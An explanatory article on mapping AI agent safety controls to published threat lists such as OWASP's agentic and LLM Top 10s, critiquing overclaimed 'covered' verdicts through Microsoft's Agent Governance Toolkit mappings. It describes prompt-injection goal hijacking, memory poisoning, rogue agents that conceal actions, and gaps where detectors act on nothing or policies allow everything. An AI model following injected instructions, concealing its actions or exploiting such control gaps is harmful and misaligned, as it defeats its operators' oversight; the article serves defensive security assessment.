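# Mapping AI agent safety controls onto published threat lists without overclaiming

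## What are AI threat lists, and why do teams map their controls onto them?

An AI threat list is a published catalogue of the ways AI systems fail or come under attack. Security communities and research organisations write these lists so that developers, security staff and managers can use the same names for the same dangers. Several recent lists cover AI agents, which are built on a large language model (LLM), plan their own steps, keep a memory and act through tools such as email, databases or a code interpreter. Teams that build or sell agents often publish a table, called a mapping, that shows their safety measures beside the items on one of these lists. Many readers will take the mapping to show how well the product is protected.

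### The vocabulary, in one example

Suppose a customer-service agent reads incoming email, and its developers let it use only three tools, which search orders, issue refunds and reply to customers. This restriction, called a tool allowlist, is a **control**, a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm. Requiring a person to approve every large refund is another control. An **entry** is one numbered item on a **threat list**, such as "ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack", in which an attacker redirects an agent to goals its owner never set. A **mapping** links a control to an entry, such as the allowlist to ASI01, and gives a **verdict** on the entry, such as covered, partial, not covered, not applicable or untested.

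Most entries contain many **variants**, the specific forms that a threat can take. OWASP's *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* (2025), a longer threat list, describes five scenarios for Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation, a threat closely related to ASI01. In one, hidden instructions in a malicious tool output cause the agent to leak sensitive data. The allowlist stops the leak if it requires a tool that isn't on the list, but not if the agent can paste the data into a reply to a customer. In another scenario, the "reflection loop trap", the attacker makes the agent analyse itself endlessly until it can no longer do its work. The allowlist doesn't prevent this because the attack needs no forbidden tool.

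"Partial" would be a defensible verdict here if the team added a sentence on which variants the control reaches. **Coverage**, the share of entries or variants with a favourable verdict, depends heavily on what the team counts. The allowlist's coverage is one out of one if the team counts entries and treats "partial" as favourable, but it might be one out of five if the team counts scenarios.

### The main lists and who writes them

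OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for its list of ten web application risks, which it has revised every few years since 2003. Its GenAI Security Project now maintains several lists for AI. Agent developers will first meet the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released on 10 December 2025. The table below follows *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post by the list's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario.

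| Entry | What happens | Incident cited at launch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions redirect an agent, for example to leak data | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | An agent puts a legitimate tool to destructive use | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let an agent operate far beyond its intended scope | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons components that the agent picks up while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
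| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary-language input ends with an attacker's code running | AutoGPT remote code execution |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | Planted material in memory changes behaviour long after the first contact | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Spoofed messages misdirect whole groups of agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | False signals spread through automated pipelines and the harm grows | None |
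| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Confident, polished explanations lead a person to approve a harmful action | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent acts on its own account, out of line with its purpose, or conceals what it does | Replit meltdown |

OWASP relied on expert judgement to select the ten entries. It says that more than 100 people contributed and that the review board included members from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give no scoring formula in their post. They mention thousands of comments on the drafts and say they designed the entries to respond to real incidents, but they name an incident for only six of the ten. The entries therefore differ in how much recorded experience supports them, which is easy to forget when a table presents them all in the same way.

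*Threats and Mitigations* is the older and more detailed of the two agentic lists. The first version, from February 2025, had fifteen threats, and summaries such as Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape* still give that number. Version 1.1, released alongside the agentic Top 10 in December 2025, added T16, abuse of the protocols agents use to communicate with tools and each other, and T17, supply chain compromise. One passage in version 1.1 still explains that the document introduces no new supply-chain threat, because the LLM list already has one, but the table a few pages later includes T17. *Threats and Mitigations* also has separate entries for threats that don't have their own in the agentic Top 10, including resource overload (T4) and untraceable actions (T8).

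OWASP limits the document to threats that agents introduce or change. It refers readers to other lists for everything else, including ordinary web, interface and model weaknesses, and calls it "imperative" that they address those threats too. A team could address all seventeen entries well and still ship an agent with a badly configured web server.

The third OWASP list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, applies to any software built on a language model, agentic or not. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to 3 August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the entries in this order: prompt injection (input that makes a model behave in ways its developer didn't intend), sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (use without limits, which runs up costs or blocks the service),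 misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many applications store text for retrieval), and improper handling of the model's output.

This edition is the first in which incident data influenced the ranking. ReversingLabs, a security vendor that interviewed the project's founder Steve Wilson, reports that the team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. A vote among practitioners still carried three-quarters of the weight. Prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP explains that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right,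 but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the threat. Either way, an entry's rank mostly reflects expert concern, so a team should not present a control for the first entry as a control for the most frequent failure.

Rankings also change between editions. Excessive agency, the fault of giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, was sixth in 2025 and is third in 2026. Unbounded consumption is now sixth, so a mapping that cites an entry by number without the year can point to the wrong threat. System prompt leakage is now called hidden context exposure and has a new scope.

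MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes ATLAS as a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI-enabled systems, modelled on MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue for conventional attacks. A technique is something an attacker does, whereas an OWASP entry is a broad class of risk that may involve no attacker, as with ASI08 and ASI10. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, so it is a taxonomy in the strict sense.

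No threat list is complete. Nguyen and colleagues compiled 193 threats to systems of several cooperating agents and scored sixteen security frameworks against them. OWASP's agentic work scored highest overall, but five of the threats appeared in none of the sixteen frameworks. The 193 threats are an imperfect benchmark, because a generative model drafted them and the paper describes an initial review by a single certified professional. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that controls covering a whole list cover every threat.

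### What the lists are for

OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the LLM Top 10 as an informational resource that raises awareness and helps organisations set priorities, with no rules or certification requirements. The agentic list has a similar purpose. Sotiropoulos and colleagues call it a shared language. When a developer, a customer and a penetration tester all say "ASI06", they at least mean the same family of attacks.

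A family of attacks is hard to test, however, and OWASP acknowledges this about its web list. *How to use the OWASP Top 10 as a standard*, published with the 2021 edition, calls the list primarily an awareness document and explains that it records risks, which are "not necessarily easily testable issues". One of the ten, insecure design, is beyond most forms of testing. Another concerns logging and monitoring. A scanner can detect missing logging, but to learn whether logging works in practice, an assessor has to interview people and look at how they handled past incidents. Of the eleven uses the guidance covers, only awareness gets an unqualified "yes". The guidance rates the list "bare minimum" for penetration testing, code review and tool support.

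For those uses, OWASP recommends its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS). Version 5.0.0 appeared in May 2025 with 17 chapters, which arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* describes as concrete requirements for use in code reviews, testing and procurement. Requirement 13.3.2, as quoted in a summary titled *OWASP : Application Security Verification Standard*, reads: "Verify that access to secret assets adheres to the principle of least privilege." An assessor can list every account that can read a given password or key, ask which of them need it, and return a pass or a fail. ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse covers some of the same ground, but an assessor cannot tell from the entry's name when the check is complete. The ASVS addresses web applications and their interfaces, so an agent developer cannot simply use it in place of an agentic list, but it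 shows what a checkable statement looks like. In September 2026 OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the donation of an Agent Control Standard, which should extend its agentic guidance towards enforcement while an agent runs.

NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), written by a penetration tester at that security firm, advises against requesting or selling a test "according to the Top 10". Part of the reason is that the categories are broad, because OWASP has merged narrow ones over the years. The ten categories now hold 248 distinct weaknesses, forty of them in the largest, according to OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). NVISO considers three of the ten highly relevant to a regular penetration test and places two outside its default scope.

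### OWASP's statement on full coverage

At the end of the 2021 guidance, OWASP warns vendors that tools cannot comprehensively detect, test or protect against the Top 10 because of the nature of several of the risks. It discourages any claim of full coverage "because it's simply untrue" and says the ASVS is the only acceptable choice for tool vendors.

Anyone who quotes the sentence should attribute it to the 2021 web list. The introduction to the 2025 web edition does not repeat it, but OWASP concedes there that practitioners "may never be able to reliably test" some important risks, so it fills two of the ten places from a survey of practitioners. Neither the launch post for the agentic Top 10 nor the release page for the 2026 LLM list has an equivalent warning.

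How well the argument applies to agents depends on who makes the claim. It is strongest against an add-on product, such as a filter that inspects an agent's messages, because the filter's vendor cannot fix a bad design in the agent itself. A team that builds the whole agent can change the design and may be able to remove some threats entirely. For example, an attacker cannot poison the long-term memory of an agent that has none. For prompt injection, though, the GenAI project's own advice makes a plain "covered" hard to justify. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the project's 2026 list advises developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model can then do. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero". On that view, an accurate verdict describes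 how much damage a fooled agent can still cause.

### Who reads a mapping

A team has good reasons of its own to make a mapping. Working through a list that outsiders wrote forces engineers to consider threats they had not thought of, and an empty cell shows them a threat to which they have mapped no control. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) supports this use. It links 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 other frameworks, partly so that organisations can assess gaps in their coverage. (A crosswalk is a mapping between two published documents.) The readme of the accompanying code repository, *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, includes the invitation "Score your coverage" for compliance officers and offers auditors a report that they can load into their governance software. This is in tension with the 2021 warning, because a score encourages comparison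 and makes full coverage the obvious target.

Most outside readers want the score more than the gaps. A buyer comparing several vendors can rarely inspect how their products work, and ten favourable rows are easy to use in a procurement questionnaire. An auditor needs a document that ties the company's measures to a recognised list. Insurers have too many applicants to test each one's agent with attacks before quoting a price, so they prefer a standard form with standard answers. A reviewer inside the company has to approve or hold the release as the launch date approaches, and an answer like "partial, except when the attacker controls the calendar feed" is not enough to decide on.

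Sellers can use a threat list to promote their products. In an endorsement published with OWASP's agentic Top 10, the security firm HUMAN lists goal hijacking, identity abuse, human trust manipulation and rogue behaviour as the threats it has been preparing the industry for, then introduces its own product, which it says lets customers govern agents "with confidence". HUMAN doesn't claim full coverage, but a buyer will probably infer that the product addresses those threats, and a mapping makes that link explicit, row by row. For engineers deciding what to build next, it is more useful to know which variant of a threat still gets through.

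## What does a single link between a control and a threat assert?

A reader who sees "tool allowlist" in the same row as "ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack" can tell that someone thinks the two are related, but not how. The allowlist might stop every hijack, stop a few, limit the damage after one, or just be something worth reading about for anyone worried about hijacking. Until the team states which relation it means, a hopeful buyer will probably assume that the allowlist stops every hijack.

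In NIST IR 8477, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) observe that many existing mappings don't describe the relationships between the items they link. Their example links a control called Identity Governance, from a cybersecurity standard, to Account Management (AC-2) in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. A reader can't tell from the link alone whether the two controls are equivalent, whether one is a prerequisite or a component of the other, or whether they merely overlap. The link saves a little time by pointing to relevant text, but the reader still has to study both documents to learn how the controls are related.

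### Five assumptions to write down first

A link's meaning depends on five things that Scarfone and colleagues ask mappers to document before they start: who will use the mapping, why they would want it, what types of concept it links, which direction it runs in, and how exhaustive it is.

Which links belong in a mapping depends on its purpose. Engineers looking for test ideas may want every connection between a control and a threat, however weak, but the same links would mislead a buyer in a procurement questionnaire. Choosing the concept types to map includes choosing a level of detail. SP 800-53 has 20 families of controls, and mapping a product to the families is quicker than mapping it to individual controls but usually less useful. An agent team has to choose in the same way between OWASP's entries and their variants. Mapping at the finest level may take more time than the result is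 worth if a document has a thousand small items.

The direction of a mapping matters because a team that starts from its controls and lists the threats each one helps with will never list a threat that none of them address. If the team starts from the threat list instead, that threat's row stays visibly empty. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships in most cases, so a missing link in a mapping made that way doesn't mean that two items are unrelated. Readers therefore need to know whether a mapping is meant to be exhaustive.

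One sentence can include all five assumptions. For the customer-service agent, it might be, "Security reviewers need to know which of our controls prevent each scenario in *Threats and Mitigations* version 1.1 so that they can decide on the release."

### NIST's four styles of relation

The simplest style is the concept crosswalk, which records only that two items are related. NIST considers it suitable for pointing readers to further information, for linking weakly related sources, and for first drafts.

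A supportive mapping describes how one item helps to achieve another. A "supports" B if A can achieve B in whole or in part, alone or in combination with other things, and "is supported by" is the same relation in reverse. Two items can also be identical (the same words), equivalent (the same meaning in different words), contrary (some elements contradict each other) or unrelated. The mapper can add one of three properties to a "supports" link:

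- **Example of:** A is one way to achieve B, but B is possible without it.
- **Integral to:** A is a component of B, and B is impossible without it.
- **Precedes:** A has to be in place before B but is not part of B.

A NIST project on zero-trust networks, which trust no user or device by default, links its Identity Governance function to different controls in different ways. The function supports AC-2, the control on account management, and is integral to it because the function includes managing accounts. The same function precedes AC-4, the control on information flow, because rules about who may send data where depend on knowing who has which permissions.

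Set-theory mapping treats the content of each item as a set. Item A can be a subset of item B, a superset of it or equal to it, the two can intersect (they overlap, but each has something the other lacks), or they can have no relationship. The mapper also has to give a rationale, which is syntactic if it compares wording, semantic if it compares meaning, and functional if it compares the results of carrying out the two items. The relationship can depend on the rationale. For example, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its Privacy Framework both have an item on managing identities and credentials, and the wording differs only in the order of a few words and in whether it says "users" or "individuals". The two items intersect syntactically but are equal semantically, provided that "users" and "individuals" mean the same thing in their respective documents.

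Finally, a structural mapping records which items sit under which in a hierarchy, as ATLAS techniques sit under tactics. It is fully objective because it only copies the source's structure, but it doesn't show whether the child is necessary to the parent.

### Which relation suits a control and a threat

NIST designed the set-theory style for similar things, such as two versions of one standard. A control is a measure and a threat is a harm, so an allowlist can't literally equal hijacking or be a subset of it. The structural style doesn't fit either, because no hierarchy contains both controls and threats.

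Set relations become useful again if the mapper compares two sets of attacks, those that the control stops and those that the entry includes. The allowlist stops only some of the attacks in OWASP's scenarios for goal manipulation, so the two sets intersect at best. An everyday reader would take "covered" to mean that the control stops every attack in the entry. That is a claim about what happens when someone attacks the agent, so a mapper can't establish it by comparing the text of two documents.

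The supportive style needs a goal on the right-hand side, and a threat isn't something the defender wants to achieve. If the mapper rewrites ASI01 as the goal "attackers cannot redirect the agent", the allowlist supports it. So does almost any other control, because the definition includes "in whole or in part", which covers a control that stops one attack in a thousand. "Supports" is therefore the word least likely to make a mapping wrong, but it is also one of the least informative, because the reader can't tell from it how much the control helps.

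None of the three properties means that the control is enough, which is what the buyer wants to know. "Example of" fits the allowlist fairly well, since a team could also keep untrusted text away from the agent. Even "integral to" means only that the goal can't be reached without the control. A lock on the front door is integral to securing a house, even if the back window is open.

A control can also make another threat worse. If a team stores full conversation logs to trace the agent's actions, it creates a new collection of customer data that an attacker could steal. A table that lists only helpful links leaves out such harmful effects. NIST's "contrary" relationship comes closest to describing them, but its definition covers contradictions between two items, not side effects.

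Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their styles can't map a technology's components to threats and countermeasures, and they allow custom styles where none of theirs fits. *Mapping Methodology*, a guide to linking security controls with attack techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK, defines a link to mean that the control may prevent the technique from succeeding. This definition is a better starting point because it names an effect on an attack. However, "may" doesn't specify when the control works, and "prevent" doesn't describe controls that only detect an attack or limit its damage.

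A more useful link would fill in those details: "The allowlist prevents a hijacked agent from leaking data through any tool not on the list. It does not prevent leaks through replies to customers." A reviewer can try to prove the first sentence wrong, and an engineer can use the second to decide what to work on next.

### Why links do not chain

A company that already has a mapping from its controls to some general security framework may find a published crosswalk from that framework to a threat list. It is tempting to join the two and skip the work of comparing the controls with the threats. Four numbered problems show what can go wrong:

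1. Attackers guess staff passwords.
2. Attackers steal staff passwords.
3. Accounts have more permissions than their work requires.
4. An agent takes major actions without approval.

Suppose control A requires staff to log in with hardware keys and addresses problems 1 and 2. Framework requirement B, called "access control", addresses problems 2 and 3, and threat entry C, on excessive agency, includes problems 3 and 4. The link between A and B is correct because they share problem 2, and the link between B and C is correct because they share problem 3. But A and C share no problems, so joining the two links would wrongly list hardware keys as a control for excessive agency, even though the agent would keep all its permissions.

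Some combinations do survive:

| A and B | B and C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| A equals B | Any relation | The same relation as between B and C |
| A is a subset of B | B is a subset of C | A is a subset of C |
| A is a superset of B | B intersects C | They have something in common |
| A is a subset of B | B intersects C | Nothing |
| A intersects B | B intersects C | Nothing |

These rules assume that both links use the same rationale and interpret B the same way. Like intersections, "supports" links can't be chained, because A may help with a part of B that does nothing for C. Scarfone and colleagues warn mappers not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C.

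*National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) describes NIST's public catalogue of links between its publications and other documents, and the limits of the tool that joins those links automatically. If two documents link to the same item in a NIST publication, the tool places them side by side. For example, requirement 3.4.1 of SP 800-171, NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government information held outside government, links to control CM-8 in SP 800-53. Four items in the Cybersecurity Framework also link to CM-8, so an analyst can shortlist those four for comparison with 3.4.1.

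Keller and colleagues describe the results, which they call "derived relationship mappings", as a starting point for the analyst's own work, neither verified nor authoritative. They add that even where the relation is "equal", implementing one element doesn't imply compliance with the other. Two "equal" mappings in the catalogue that share a passage don't guarantee a third, as they would in set theory, because each is an expert's judgement about two passages of prose, and two experts with different purposes may have read the shared passage differently.

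### How two catalogues record relations

The OLIR catalogue accepts all four styles except the structural one. NIST's submission guidance, *National OLIR Program* (2024), requires little more for a crosswalk row than the identifiers of the two items and a description of the NIST one. A set-theory row must also have a relation and a rationale. A supportive row needs a relation type and an explanation, although the guidance lists the explanation as required in one place and optional in another.

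Submitters can add a strength score from 0 to 10. NIST gives only rough bands for setting it, such as 7 to 9 for two items that are much more similar than dissimilar. The score measures how similar two texts are, so it can't measure how well a control protects against a threat. NIST tells submitters to enter "N/A" for documents at very different levels of abstraction. It also asks them to choose the relation and rationale that maximise the score, which would tend to raise the scores of doubtful cases.

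A place in the catalogue doesn't make a link correct. NIST screens each submission and opens it to public comment for 30 days. But when a mapping links a NIST document to a third party's, Keller and colleagues classify it as "unilateral", meaning NIST has not validated what the submitter asserts. In February 2026, P-SSCRM (2026), a framework for managing software supply chain risk, announced that the programme had accepted its crosswalk to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. That crosswalk is unilateral by this definition. NIST's *Informative Reference Catalog* web page advises federal civilian agencies to look for government-authored mappings first and to use third-party ones only if there are none.

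The Secure Controls Framework (SCF), a catalogue of controls that its publisher maps to many laws and standards, follows NIST's set-theory style. Each row of a mapping has a relation, a rationale and a strength, which the SCF's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* grades from 1 (nominal) to 10 (strong). The publisher also records failures to match. The SCF's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001:2024* (2026), which covers the international standard for managing AI, gives the clauses on scope and normative references the relation "No Relationship" and a strength of 0. Those two clauses are easy cases, but recording failures to match lets a reader distinguish a link that the mapper rejected from one that the mapper never considered.

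The same format works less well for attacks. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) MITRE ATTCK* (2026) has seven rows for T1001 Data Obfuscation, in which an attacker disguises the traffic to and from a compromised machine. All seven are labelled "functional" and "intersects with", with a strength of 3. One links the technique to monitoring at the network boundary, which could plausibly catch disguised traffic. Another links it to an oversight function that reports to the organisation's executives. For OS Credential Dumping, the theft of passwords from an operating system, one of the linked controls is recurring data backups, whose stated purpose is to keep data available. Backups don't stop anyone from stealing passwords, and an unprotected backup of a password store is another copy a thief could find.

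Chaining is the likely explanation. The SCF cites a set of mappings between ATT&CK and SP 800-53 as its source, so its publisher probably mapped ATT&CK to SP 800-53 and then SP 800-53 to its own controls. The control on secure baseline configurations appears twice for the same technique, as it would if two different SP 800-53 controls had led to it.

### Which relations AI crosswalks use

On 25 May 2026 OWASP published a crosswalk between its agentic Top 10 and AIUC-1, a certification standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. It runs in both directions, so a reader can start from a requirement or from a threat. OWASP's release page, *AIUC-1* (2026), says the standard's controls "align" with threats such as goal hijacking and memory poisoning. It doesn't define "align", so the safest reading under NIST's definitions is a bare crosswalk, meaning only that the items are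 related. Such a link doesn't show that a company with an AIUC-1 certificate has dealt with the threat. OWASP's gap analysis is more informative because it identifies eight areas in which AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements, including agent identity and containment while the agent runs. For its larger crosswalk to 25 frameworks, OWASP uses the word "address", again without a definition on the release page.

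Crosswalks between governance documents can be just as bare. NIST hosts one that puts items from its AI Risk Management Framework beside clauses of ISO 42001. An item on setting up the risk management process through transparent policies is listed beside three clauses on risk assessment and risk treatment, with no indication of whether the clauses satisfy it. NIST cautions on its *Crosswalk Documents* page, which lists these files, that a listing doesn't imply that either resource comprehensively covers the other.

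The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry non-profit, uses a scale of its own. For its draft Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping* (2025), which it opened to public peer review, the scale was full, partial or no alignment. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, reports the results for the current version of the CSA's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of 247 controls, against five frameworks. The scale is now no gap, partial gap and full gap:

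| Framework | CSA's alignment rating | Controls with no gap | Controls with a partial gap | Controls with a full gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 | Highest | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO 42001 | High | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1 | High | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | Moderate | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST AI RMF and AI 600-1 | Lower | 18 | 119 | 110 |

In NIST's vocabulary, "no gap" would be roughly "equal" or "subset of", and "full gap" would be "no relationship". Every row adds up to 247, the number of CSA controls, so the figures show how many of those controls have a counterpart in the other framework, not how much of that framework they satisfy. If ISO 42001 gained a hundred requirements that matched nothing in the matrix, its row would stay the same. Yet Bregkou cites the 145 controls without a gap, 59% of the total, to support using the matrix as an "implementation bridge" to ISO 42001. That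 use depends on how much of ISO 42001 the CSA controls satisfy.

The ratings involve further judgement. AIUC-1 has a larger share of full gaps than the EU AI Act but a better rating. Bregkou explains that 97 of AIUC-1's 104 full gaps concern matters such as physical security and staffing, which it deliberately leaves to other standards. That is a fair reason, but a reader who sees only the word "High" won't know it, or know that the other seven gaps include a control against prompt injection.

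## How does a mapping come to claim more than the controls do?

A mapping can exaggerate a product's protection even if every feature it names exists. This usually happens when the team goes from "the product has this feature" to "covered". Readers rarely see that step because the finished table shows only the verdict, but they can see it in Microsoft's mappings of its Agent Governance Toolkit. In 2026 Microsoft mapped the toolkit onto two OWASP lists and published both results. It used a different evidence standard (a rule about what it had to show before giving a verdict) for each list.

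### One toolkit, two evidence standards

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that sits between an agent and its tools. A policy engine checks each action the agent attempts against the developer's rules and allows or blocks it. Other packages give each agent a cryptographic identity, limit its privileges and cut off agents that keep failing. In the launch post, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, its creator Imran Siddique calls it the first "to address all 10 OWASP agentic AI risks".

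Microsoft's March 2026 page *OWASP Agentic Top 10* has a table that marks all ten rows "Covered" with a green tick and names a component as the reason for each. For example, it lists the policy engine for ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack. For ASI08 Cascading Failures, it lists circuit breakers, which isolate a failing agent before the failure spreads.

The second mapping, Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), followed in April and used a much stricter method. Microsoft scanned the code twice, independently, and recorded the file and line of every mitigation it found. It then tried to bypass each one and checked the results for wrong citations and missed sub-risks. It rated nine of the ten entries as partially mitigated and the other, model theft, as out of scope because the toolkit doesn't host models. For six of the ten entries, it found detection code that wasn't connected to anything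 that could block an action.

The evidence standard explains the difference better than the lists' different threats do, though those could explain some of it. Microsoft also points to the evidence standard. It required only "capability presence" for the agentic mapping, and it expects that the stricter method would reveal similar gaps there. This is a prediction and not a test result, but it is supported by four pairs of entries that Microsoft names as overlapping. In all four, the agentic entry is "covered" and the LLM entry is "partial". One of the pairs is supply chain risk, which Microsoft describes as the same risk with a different framing.

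The verdict on goal hijack is the hardest to defend. Microsoft defines the threat as manipulating an agent's objectives through "indirect prompt injection or poisoned inputs". In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. A short program meant to illustrate the verdict gives an agent a read-only policy and makes it try to delete a production database. The policy engine blocks the deletion, and a comment in the code reads "goal hijack prevented". But if an attacker had changed the agent's goal, the agent would still have that goal after the deletion was blocked, and could pursue it through any action the policy allows.

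Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives the example of a policy that lets an agent read a database and send Slack messages. The agent could then post the customer list in a public channel, because the toolkit judges each action separately. Microsoft also states there that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts the agent's reasoning, even though Microsoft's own definition of goal hijack names that route. A line under the agentic table refers readers to the limitations page, but a buyer who copies the table into a procurement file will probably leave that line out.

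Microsoft has published two further mappings that deal with the same problem. Microsoft's *OWASP MCP Top 10* concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)* is a revised agentic mapping. Altogether, Microsoft has given five answers on attacks that redirect an agent through its input:

| Document | Name of the threat | Answer | Reason given |
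|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's first agentic mapping | Agent Goal Hijack | Covered | The policy engine checks every action |
| Microsoft's revised agentic mapping | Agent Goal Hijack | Full | A pattern filter checks incoming messages |
| Microsoft's LLM mapping | Prompt Injection | Partial | Detection relies on patterns and is optional |
| Microsoft's MCP mapping | Intent Flow Subversion | Partial | Pattern matching misses sophisticated attacks |
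| Microsoft's limitations page | Indirect prompt injection | Not detected | The toolkit governs actions, not reasoning |

The five threats aren't identical, but they overlap enough to make the "full" rating for pattern matching in the second row hard to justify when it gets only "partial" in the next two.

Microsoft's *Compliance*, an index of all its mappings, now names the revised version as canonical for the agentic list. In that version, supply chain risk, memory poisoning and human trust exploitation have dropped to "partial" since the first version. Yet Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, a later post for developers, still says the toolkit "maps to all 10" agentic categories. A note beside that statement warns that the toolkit doesn't yet connect sequences of permitted calls that may add up to an attack.

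Microsoft deserves credit for making this comparison possible by publishing the favourable table, the strict one and the limitations. It labels its mappings as internal self-assessments, and on the index page it invites readers to report any mismatch between the software and a claimed control. In its *Reference Implementation*, a description of the toolkit offered as supporting material, Microsoft declines to claim that any single product completely solves the agentic Top 10. Most vendors publish only the equivalent of the favourable table, so outsiders can't tell whether a stricter check would change it.

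### Detection that nothing acts on

For the LLM mapping, Microsoft lists eight parts of the toolkit that detect or calculate something without affecting what the agent does. One scans text for injected instructions, but none of the adapters that connect the toolkit to agent frameworks calls it before an action. Another counts the tokens (units of text) an agent uses and sends warnings, but doesn't stop an agent that has exceeded its budget. A "scope guard" checks whether an agent is changing too many files, but no other code uses the result. Another check runs after each action and measures how far the output has drifted from a baseline, but it approves the action whatever the score.

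A related fault is harder to notice. The toolkit has a confidence threshold, 0.8 by default, that should hold back actions the agent is unsure about. But none of the adapters supplies a confidence value, so there is nothing to compare with the threshold. Someone who saw the sensible default in the settings file would assume that the threshold worked.

In the launch post, Siddique says an "automated kill switch" helps against rogue agents. When Microsoft traced the switch for the LLM mapping, it found only one trigger in the code, a command that a person has to enter. For agents built on Microsoft's own Agent Framework, the toolkit can block rogue behaviour automatically by other means. For agents on the other frameworks, the toolkit can flag the behaviour, but someone has to act on the flag.

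Microsoft says it separated detection from enforcement so that operators could decide what to block. This is reasonable, because wrongly blocking legitimate work can be harmful. But it means the toolkit detects the threat and the operator has to build the prevention. The word "covered" doesn't convey this. Microsoft recommends adding optional connections, and estimates that one such project would close gaps in five entries.

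All these components would pass a check for capability presence. Microsoft's *Tutorial 18 — Compliance Verification & Attestation* describes a command, "agt verify", that automates such a check. In basic mode, the command tries to import ten software components, one for each risk, and calculates the percentage it finds. The sample output shows 100% coverage and a grade of A, and a sample script in the tutorial clears an agent with that grade for deployment. But a successful import shows only that a component is installed, so a detector that no other code calls would pass just as well as one that stops attacks.

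The command also produces a record with a cryptographic hash, which lets an auditor detect later changes to the record. The hash doesn't make the check itself stronger. Microsoft's evidence mode is a better alternative, because it reads a file produced by the running system. The file lists the loaded policies, whether they deny anything, which tools the agent has and where its logs go. With the strict option, the command fails if the evidence is missing or weak. Evidence mode would catch an agent with no rules, but it still examines the configuration without attacking anything.

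Unconnected code also appears outside Microsoft. The *Changelog* of a separate guardrail project lists as a known limitation that the software loads a scanner written in Rust but doesn't use it on the main path. An import check would find that scanner too.

### Protection that starts switched off

Microsoft writes on its first agentic page that the policy engine "enforces deny-by-default", meaning an agent can do only what someone has explicitly permitted. But according to its limitations page, an engine with no policies loaded allows everything. A developer who installs the toolkit but forgets to load the policy files therefore gets no protection, while the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft credits an outside red team, Periculo, with identifying this risk.

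Both statements can be true because they describe different configurations. In strict mode the engine denies by default, and Microsoft recommends that mode for production. But "covered" doesn't specify a mode, and buyers will reasonably assume that the verdict applies to the product as shipped. Siddique warns in the launch post that "optional security tends to go unadopted."

Molecule AI's *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Coverage* shows a better way to treat an optional control. Molecule AI, a small company whose platform runs agents, rates itself "partial" on sandbox escapes, in which an agent breaks out of its isolated environment. One reason is that agents can contact any outside address unless the operator sets up filtering, and the company doesn't assume that the operator has done so.

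### One variant decides the whole entry

The revised agentic mapping gives ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution the verdict "full". As evidence, Microsoft cites a static reviewer, a program that reads source code without running it. The reviewer flags one unsafe way of loading stored data, and other rules forbid two functions that run text as code. These precautions are useful, but they address mistakes in the code that developers write before release, while ASI05 is about an agent that turns ordinary-language input into running code. An agent with a legitimate code interpreter could pass the review and still run an attacker's program.

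The first agentic mapping rated the same entry equally favourably, but cited quite different controls, namely privilege tiers, resource limits and isolated execution. These are more relevant because they limit what hostile code can do once it runs. Neither page lists the variants of ASI05 and shows which ones the controls leave unaddressed.

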